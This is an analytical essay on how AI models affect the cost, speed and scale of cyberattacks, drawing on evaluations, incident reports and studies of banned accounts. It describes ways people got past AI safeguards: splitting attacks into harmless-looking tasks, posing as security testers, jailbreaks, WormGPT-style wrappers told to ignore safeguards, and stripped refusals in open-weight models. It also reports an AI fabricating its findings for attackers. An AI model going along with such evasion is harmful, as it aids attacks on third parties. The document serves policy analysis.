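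FrontierCyber, a harder test from the security company Irregular, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had cost the same, the cost per solved challenge would have fallen by about 60 percent. The actual drop was probably larger, because GPT-6 Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less when Irregular assumed equal token prices.

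The zero-days it found included one in a widely used open-source database, and its exploit for that flaw let an attacker run commands on the server. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's *sandbox*, which confines such programs, so an attacker targeting a normal browser would need a second exploit to escape it. A vulnerability that costs little to find may therefore be only one part of an expensive attack.

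Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. It did better on the "hard" challenges (39 percent) than on the "medium" ones (30 percent). Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, which was evidently a rough guide.

OpenAI's experts also led assessments of GPT-6 Astra. In one, the model took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The tested version of the software lacked some of the protections in the official release, and adapting the exploit took another 12 hours. In another assessment, the model found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and wrote an exploit for its hardened core within 12 hours.

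At the hourly cost of the Zero Energy runs, those 41 hours would come to a little over $400. The comparable human figure is the $206,700 that Rodriguez and colleagues estimated for weaponisation, although that stage covers more than writing an exploit. The $400 is almost certainly too low, because it excludes the experts' time and any unsuccessful searches. But the full cost would have to be several hundred times higher to eliminate the saving.

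OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI put both GPT-6.2 models at this level, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results to support the second condition. This is hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding about GPT-6 Astra, which also solved Zero Energy, unless the two organisations mean different things by "hardened".

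AISI also used models to look for security flaws in its own research platform. One model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. That figure understates the full cost because it leaves out other searches and staff time. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. AISI had expected automated analysis of its source code to need little human work, but only the most experienced engineers could separate the important reports from the noise.

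Attackers have less sorting to do than defenders, who must decide which of hundreds of reports deserve a repair. An attacker can try each supposed exploit on a private copy of the software and keep the first that works. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI models for everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to use them on one part.

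Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI to make vulnerabilities easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. But he also said the eventual effect could be positive if software makers use the same tools to find and fix flaws, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September 2026.

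Faster patching raises the cost of maintaining a stock of exploits, which is one of the fixed costs of attacking. If a new exploit costs half as much as before but lasts only a quarter as long, keeping a working one on hand costs twice as much. This would hurt groups that stockpile exploits more than groups that use them immediately or attack organisations that are slow to install updates.

### From the price of a run to the price of an operation

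AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, but ordinary customers cannot do that. In tests of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates do not show how much the safeguards add to the cost of an attack, because an attacker who finds a method that works may be able to use it repeatedly, and one whose account OpenAI closes may have to start again. Attackers can also avoid the safeguards and account closures by using a less capable open-weight model.

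A less capable model may be enough for an attack if it has the right software. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their hacking ability, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind Mythos. Its testers then gave Sonnet 5 an attack *harness*, a program that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. With the harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Once someone has written a harness, copying it costs almost nothing. An attacker may therefore be able to spend less than the price of the best model.

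AI has made less progress at evading detection. On Irregular's shorter tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It succeeded at evading detection 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An espionage group that needs to stay in a network for months would have to pay people for that skill or accept a much greater chance of losing its access.

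A further fall in the model's price would hardly matter to the five specialists who spent $400,000 on the heart-pump designs. Cutting their model bill from $168 to $17 would save them $151, while doing without one of the specialists would save tens of thousands of dollars. On present evidence, the easiest to replace would be those who find vulnerabilities and move through the network, and the hardest would be whoever keeps the company from noticing.

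## Whether AI makes attacks faster

Investigators see an attack only when it touches a network they watch, so they cannot tell how long the whole attack took. If the specialists who stole the heart-pump designs had finished in three weeks instead of four months, nobody outside the group would have known. Investigators instead measure how soon attackers exploit a flaw once it is public, how soon an intruder spreads from the first computer to others, and how many organisations one operator can attack at once.

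### From disclosure to exploitation

When a software maker announces a flaw, it usually releases a *patch*, a change to the code that fixes the flaw. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The best 2026 figure for how long they take comes from the security firm VulnCheck, whose *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June. The median time from a flaw's publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

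However, very fast attacks did not become more common. Attackers had exploited 23 percent of these flaws by the day of publication, compared with 29 percent in 2025. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put the 2024 figure at 23.6 percent, so there is no steady trend. VulnCheck's breakdown by age implies that the share exploited within 31 days barely changed, from 38 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. The median fell mainly because the share of flaws more than a year old dropped from 36 to 30 percent.

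Some of that could happen without any attacker working faster. Greig (2026) reported in *Google*, a news story about research by Google's threat analysts, that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw in a hundred within a month of publication and another one in a hundred after two years. With 5,000 disclosures a month, they start on 50 new flaws and 50 old ones each month. If disclosures double, they start on 100 new ones but still only 50 old ones, because the old ones were published before the increase. The typical exploited flaw is then much younger, even though attackers take as long as before to exploit each one. AI may have contributed by helping researchers find more flaws, which is different from speeding up attacks.

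Other firms get far more dramatic numbers because they measure from a different event or choose different flaws. Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities had dropped from 8.5 days to 5. Mandiant estimated the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation came, on average, a week before the patch. A few zero-days that attackers had used for months could pull that mean below zero.

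CrowdStrike (2026) looked only at flaws with published, working exploit code. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. In one case in April, a group linked to Belarus was active just over 20 hours after a researcher published details and code for a Linux flaw. Copying published code takes little skill and no AI. CrowdStrike acknowledges on its blog that the pattern "predates the emergence of frontier AI models", but in the subtitle of its press release on the same research, it describes attackers who "operationalize AI to exploit vulnerabilities within hours".

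The evidence that AI can shorten this interval comes from individual cases. GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* (2026) reconstructs one of them. PaperCut, which makes software for managing office printers, announced two flaws on 27 August 2026. On 31 August an attacker who probably spoke Russian set AI agents to compare the patched and unpatched versions. In just under four hours, the agents wrote an exploit, tested it and ran it successfully against an organisation in Australia. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes recovered files that show the same progression from research to a working attack tool.

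This attack took four days by the usual measure, but the attacker started only near the end of that period. Statistics on time to exploitation therefore combine how fast attackers work with when they start, and AI mostly affects how fast they work. If a group starts on a flaw after ten weeks and then needs four hours instead of four days, the published median will barely change.

AI may also let attackers start before there is a patch to study. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the Cambridge computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose agents found an exploit when he had only a rough idea of the flaw. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, telling only the few people who need to know. This practice becomes dangerous if a rumour is enough to find an exploit. However, Madhavapeddy was a defender testing the idea, and Google's researchers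 said only that it was "possible" that attackers found AI more useful for exploiting patched flaws than for discovering new ones.

### From the first computer to the rest of the network

*Breakout time* is the time between an intruder's first access and the first move to another machine. It matters because an intrusion is much easier to clean up on one computer than on a thousand. CrowdStrike reported in February 2026 that the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest took 27 seconds. The average was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). The average fell by about a fifth a year from 2021 to 2024, then by 40 percent in 2025.

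National Technology News' *AI cyber attacks grow by nearly 100 per cent in 2025* (2026) credits AI with all of the latest change, which it expresses as a 65 percent increase in speed. The averages do not support this, because they do not separate intruders who used AI from those who did not, and they began to fall before criminals had useful models.

Causes other than AI could plausibly explain the faster times. Many gangs now buy access from specialists instead of breaking in themselves. Mandiant found that the median time between the first break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The specialists had begun installing the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the buyers could start work at once. Better defence could also lower the average breakout time. If defenders catch slow intruders before they spread,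 those intrusions have no breakout time to record, so the average includes only the faster ones.

The PaperCut attacker's agents were also quick at this stage. GreyNoise saw them gain full administrative control of 12 victims' networks, several of which belonged to schools, between 5 and 144 minutes after they began trying. These times are not comparable with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, which covers only the first move to a second machine. No one timed a skilled human on the same 12 networks.

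Attackers sometimes prefer to move slowly, because rushing through a network makes them easier to detect. The median time that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's cases grew by three days in 2025, and one family of espionage malware stayed in place for nearly 400 days. A breakout time of 29 minutes might be a mistake in the theft of the heart-pump designs.

### The campaign disclosed in November 2025

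The clearest claim that AI lets a few people attack many targets at once came from the AI company Anthropic. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September of that year and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic said it succeeded in "a handful" of cases.

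The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They built a framework around it that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of the model. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. This deception worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them.

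After a person chose the targets, Claude surveyed their systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tried stolen passwords on one system after another. It searched the data it reached and sorted the results by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude also kept notes that let the operators resume after a break, and Anthropic saw signs that the operators passed their access to other teams.

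People still made the consequential decisions, approving the step from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions per target. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the human five to twenty minutes.

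At five decisions per target and ten minutes per decision, 30 targets would need 25 hours of human attention, which one operator could manage in a working week. This estimate excludes the work of building the framework, and Anthropic did not say how many people were involved.

They also limit how much faster any one attack can get. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it instantly, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, as long as the remaining work takes the same time as before. The limit is five times as fast if AI does 80 percent of the work and ten times if it does 90 percent. In practice, Claude took hours, and an agent that needs approval at night may have to wait until someone is awake to give it.

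Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report* stated in February 2026 that nobody had yet reported an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end. The report also listed similar failures in research settings, such as agents that lost track of what they had done.

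Outsiders doubted Anthropic's account from the start. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the research as dubious and accused those behind such warnings of wanting open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic did not name any victims or publish the server addresses or file fingerprints that other security firms would need to look for the same intruders.

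The report contains partial answers. The false identity and the harmless-looking jobs explain how the operators could have got more cooperation than an ordinary user. Anthropic wrote that it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations and industry partners, so some outsiders could presumably check its work, although the public could not. The next day it corrected its summary, which had claimed "thousands of requests per second". There were thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Anthropic also argued that the abilities the attackers exploited make Claude valuable for defence, which is reasonable but will not reassure anyone who suspects that the report was meant to promote Claude.

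The estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work is harder to defend, because Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude. If the operators spent weeks writing their framework or checking results with other tools, the AI's true share was lower. The campaign also relied overwhelmingly on commodity hacking tools, though the way the group coordinated them was new.

### Hundreds of victims in two days

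The PaperCut campaign is easier to check because GreyNoise published addresses and file fingerprints. It is also the best 2026 evidence on the number of targets per operator. The attacker used hundreds of agents running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex software. The agents broke into 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The main wave began on 1 September, when they entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise refers to a single "actor", which could be one person or several.

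AI almost certainly did the work, but it is less clear whether AI was necessary for the speed, because attackers have long been able to run one exploit against many machines with an ordinary script. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, without AI or a human operator. A script could also have entered those 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The agents contributed by writing the tool in an afternoon, repairing it when it failed, and then continuing the attack inside different networks.

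The agents succeeded much less often as that work got harder. They collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 systems and deeper system secrets from 147. They gained control of the whole network in only 12 cases, or under 3 percent, partly because the attacker did not immediately follow up every break-in. The agents were also hard to control. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but the victims included organisations in China, Kazakhstan and Brazil. That could be a serious problem for a criminal who relies on the local police taking no interest.

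Together with Anthropic's report, the case suggests that AI has increased the number of attacks a small group can run more than it has sped up a difficult attack on one well-defended target. The case also makes the 2025 account more believable, because if a presumably criminal attacker with a freely available model could do this in August 2026, a state-backed group with a frontier model could plausibly have run attacks on 30 targets a year earlier.

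### Figures from firms that sell defences

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell security products, and customers who believe that attackers move in minutes are more likely to pay for automated protection. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warns about autonomous attacks and introduces Google's product for stopping them in the same sentence. But these companies also have data that nobody else has, because they work inside the networks that attackers enter, so each figure should be judged by the evidence behind it.

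Sophos's *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) says that AI has cut attackers' workflows "from weeks to days". Sophos draws on observations from more than 625,000 customers, but it describes only one case in support, in which a single group ran about 12 AI agents inside a customer's network. The agents wrote and tested ways of getting past security products, including Sophos's own, and produced nearly 80 program modules and more than 70 evasion techniques in a few days. The "weeks" are Sophos's judgement of how long people would have taken to do the same work.

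The case is still informative because it concerns preparation, which neither breakout time nor time to exploitation measures. Irregular found the least progress between models in evading detection, but a group that can test dozens of variations in a few days may not need a model that succeeds on the first try. Sophos also said that AI was speeding up familiar operations and that evidence of entirely new types of attack remained limited.

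CrowdStrike's reports draw on more data. Its hunters send customers more than 36,000 notifications a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). Earlier editions of the company's August report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, but the 2026 edition also counts automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Even with automated attacks included, total intrusions rose by only about 4 percent, compared with 27 percent the year before. CrowdStrike says this is because attackers were putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns.

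Two statements deserve extra weight because they go against the commercial interests of the firms that made them. CrowdStrike acknowledged that rapid exploitation came before frontier models. Mandiant concluded, after more than 500,000 hours of investigations, that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Mandiant's findings cover 2025, and the models used in the PaperCut campaign came later.

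### The exposure window

Faster attackers do more damage only if defenders fail to keep up. The *exposure window* is the time a defender takes to install a patch minus the time an attacker takes to exploit the flaw, both counted from the day the patch comes out. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) similarly describes two clocks, one for the defender and one for the attacker.

Suppose the heart-pump company takes 43 days to install a patch, and an attacker without AI needs 30 days to build a working exploit. The 43-day figure is the median in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

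| Situation | Days to patch | Days to exploit | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 43 | 30 | 13 days |
| Only the attacker uses AI | 43 | 2 | 41 days |
| The defender saves as many days as the attacker | 15 | 2 | 13 days |
| The defender speeds up further | 5 | 2 | 3 days |
| The attacker strikes a week before the patch | 5 | −7 | 12 days |

When only the attacker speeds up, the window more than triples. It can grow by at most two more days after that, because the attacker has only two days left to save, so any further change depends almost entirely on the defender. If the company uses AI to test and install updates within 15 days, the window returns to its original length. If it finishes within five days, the company is safer than it was before either side had AI. If both sides had halved their original times, the window would also have halved, to six and a half days.

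The last row is the exception. Installing patches faster doesn't help before a patch exists, so the company's only protection for that first week is to notice the intruder. Software makers can help by finding flaws before attackers do. Microsoft has built a system of several AI models that finds, confirms and helps repair vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's evidence up to June 2026 was encouraging. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws.

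Finding more flaws also means more patches to install, and defenders have been getting slower at installing them. Verizon's median patching time rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, while the number of urgent flaws grew considerably, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). Although AI can write a patch in minutes, a hospital still has to find a time when it can switch off the affected machine to install it.

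## Which attackers gain access

How an attacker gets a model affects what the attacker can do with it and for how long. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign used a DeepSeek model that anyone can download, and could have run a private copy if DeepSeek had objected. The spies whom Anthropic caught in 2025 depended on Anthropic's service, and the company closed their accounts as it found them.

### Routes to a capable model

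The easiest way for an attacker to gain access is to open an account with a company that runs a frontier model and try to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how these safeguards work on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and later searches its records for patterns of misuse. During a conversation, smaller AI systems called *classifiers* block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent, so an attacker who fools a classifier slightly should get only something harmless. As a result, the model sometimes refuses legitimate requests from programmers.

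Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can ignore most of this, and can often reverse the model's training to refuse, as AISI points out. Sometimes they hardly need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive tasks set by the safety group SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits.

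The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, so running a private copy usually requires renting expensive machines. But models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach a given level of frontier performance within a year, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

Attackers can gain access to AI models through stolen accounts. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig reported that intruders had stolen companies' cloud credentials, apparently to sell access to the AI models those companies paid for. Sysdig calculated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. The model's safeguards still apply to anyone who buys this access. But if the developer notices the abuse, it closes the victim's account, and the seller can move on to another.

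Other sellers package a model for criminals. WormGPT, which appeared on hacking forums in 2023, apparently ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 Cato Networks examined two newer products with the same name and found they were the general-purpose models Grok and Mixtral with instructions to ignore their safeguards. Such a product saves the buyer some work, but it is no more capable than the underlying model unless the seller adds a good harness, like the one that helped Sonnet 5 rival Mythos in Booz Allen's tests.

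### How far open-weight models lag

An ability that only closed models have becomes much easier to misuse once an open-weight model catches up. AISI estimated how long catching up takes by comparing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on its cyber ranges. CAISI made its own comparison. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) placed GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, on a similar index.

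| Test | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber evaluations | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

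AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Barry's figure comes from an index that uses different tests, so it does not mean the gap has widened again.

The same lag also leaves a model further behind when progress is faster. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every eight months, a model six and a half months behind can handle tasks about 57 percent as long as the best models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, which is AISI's more recent estimate, the figure is 38 percent.

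OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one will match it in May or June 2027. AISI cautioned against this kind of extrapolation in July, because it could not tell whether open-weight developers would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Z.ai may have repeated that jump within weeks with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model was strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had been in April.

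Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It reports that the model turned them into working "one-click" exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can make such exploits without an account with an American company, though each is worth less than a lasting zero-day because it loses much of its value when the update arrives.

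### Before the weights are public

Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 could be dangerous, partly because it had trained the model in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first.

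Two weeks is very little time for defenders, since the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to install a patch. Even if a partner had found a flaw and the software's maker had fixed it on the first day, most organisations would still have been vulnerable when the weights came out. Anthropic gave its partners a much longer head start with Mythos Preview, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai objected to that arrangement, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools, not just the companies a closed-model developer chooses.

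Z.ai screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains it to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past these safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look reckless, but CAISI's and SaferAI's findings on GLM-5.2 make the result easier to believe.

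Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot, was not very dangerous. It scored 32.2 percent in a British and American evaluation of cyberattack ability in which leading US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much stronger, and Moonshot announced in October that it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive abilities (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights.

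*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over it. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but this would barely hinder an attacker who can retry. If each attempt costs the same, the cost per success rises by only 12 percent.

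Removing attack material from a model's training data should protect against misuse for longer than teaching the model to refuse, because an attacker has to put the missing knowledge back. They could do this by training a private copy on attack material or by supplying the relevant documents with each request. The modest effect on the score suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from its general skill with code, which no developer wants to remove.

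### The US order of June 2026

A government can restrict access to a model only while somebody controls that access. On 12 June 2026, for example, the United States ordered Anthropic to withhold two versions of one model from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had released both versions on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both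 models off for everyone.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, Amazon's method gave attackers no added capability. Anthropic was defending its product, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the comparison.

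Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

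While Fable 5 was unavailable, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes it as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on agentic tasks, at about half the running cost. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a Lawfare newsletter, that models like this had ended the debate over who should have Mythos.

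That overstates the case, since AISI and CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with models from February 2026 or earlier. If open-weight models are half a year behind, withholding a frontier model keeps its newest abilities from most attackers for about that long, and defenders can use the time. But the June order also withheld the models from foreign defenders, and it was a response to something older models could already do.

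### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Companies that run their own models can see what attackers ask for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each user's actions and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations.

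They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a substantial score. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, and a high score does not mean an attack succeeded or was likely to succeed.

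Most users wanted help with preparation. Two thirds of users (560) worked on malware, and 84 percent used Claude to help evade defences. Judging by Irregular's tests, evasion, the most common request, may be something models do comparatively badly. Only 54 users, or 6.5 percent, had Claude help them move between machines inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

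The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12 percent and requests for phishing by 8.6 percent, while requests to look up accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent. Guru and colleagues saw more users with low or moderate skills asking for help with live operations.

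A user's skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a guide to risk. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had tried more. The group was distinguished by the framework it had built around Claude.

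These are only some of the users whom one company caught, because, as Anthropic notes, the researchers needed enough detail to analyse each case. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Attackers' choice of model might also explain part of it. For example, if 33 of every 100 caught users were dangerous and 41 of the other 67 switched to an open-weight model, the dangerous share would rise to 56 percent without any new dangerous attackers. If the dangerous users left first instead, the figures would understate the rise in risk.

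Selection may also have made skill and risk seem less connected in the study than they are among attackers in general, because Anthropic is likely to notice people who are skilled or make alarming requests but unlikely to notice unskilled people with mild requests. The study is good evidence that unskilled people now ask a model to do advanced tasks. It cannot show how many got what they wanted, or what people do with models that nobody monitors.

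### Criminals

Criminals without technical skill could already buy a lot of help before AI. Specialists sell access to networks they have broken into, and ransomware gangs lend their software to partners for a share of the ransom. AI gives these criminals an advantage only where it adds to what they could already buy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of this underground economy, but that agents running on private machines could transform it by helping with many tasks at once.

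AI makes criminals less dependent on partners. A criminal who hires a specialist has to share the money and trust someone who may be a fraud or a police informant. A criminal who uses a model instead avoids sharing the money and doesn't have to trust a partner, although a company that runs a model may report its users. The criminal still has to collect the ransom and launder it.

The best-documented cases are of this kind. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic also described a seller in Britain who offered ransomware for between $400 and $1,200 and seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude. The Edinburgh researchers, by contrast, found criminals experimenting with AI and getting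 little real benefit. Both findings can be true if a few criminals benefit greatly and most do not, as also happens when businesses adopt many new tools.

### Terrorists

RAND's capacity levels place well-resourced terrorist organisations alongside major criminal groups, but few terrorist organisations have had many hackers of their own. The Islamic State's best-known attempt at hacking relied on an outsider. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, broke into an American retailer's server and gave the group the personal details of about 1,300 US military and government personnel, which its supporters then published as a list of targets. An AI model could have removed the group's need to find an outside hacker.

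Terrorists also avoid some of the limits that criminals still face with AI. They want to cause damage, so they don't need to collect a ransom, and they may not care about being identified. The risk of arrest, *r* in the earlier inequality, is then close to zero, so a fall in the cost of an attempt matters more. If the capability is already beyond control, as Uren and the security agencies he discusses believe, terrorists can get it as easily as anyone.

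James Lewis took a more restrained view in *Assessing the Risks of Cyber Terrorism, Cyber War and Other Cyber Threats*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, published in 2002, long before these models existed. He argued that terrorists might well try cyberattacks but would probably be disappointed by the effects, because societies cope with power cuts and broken systems all the time, and a bomb does more damage and causes more fear.

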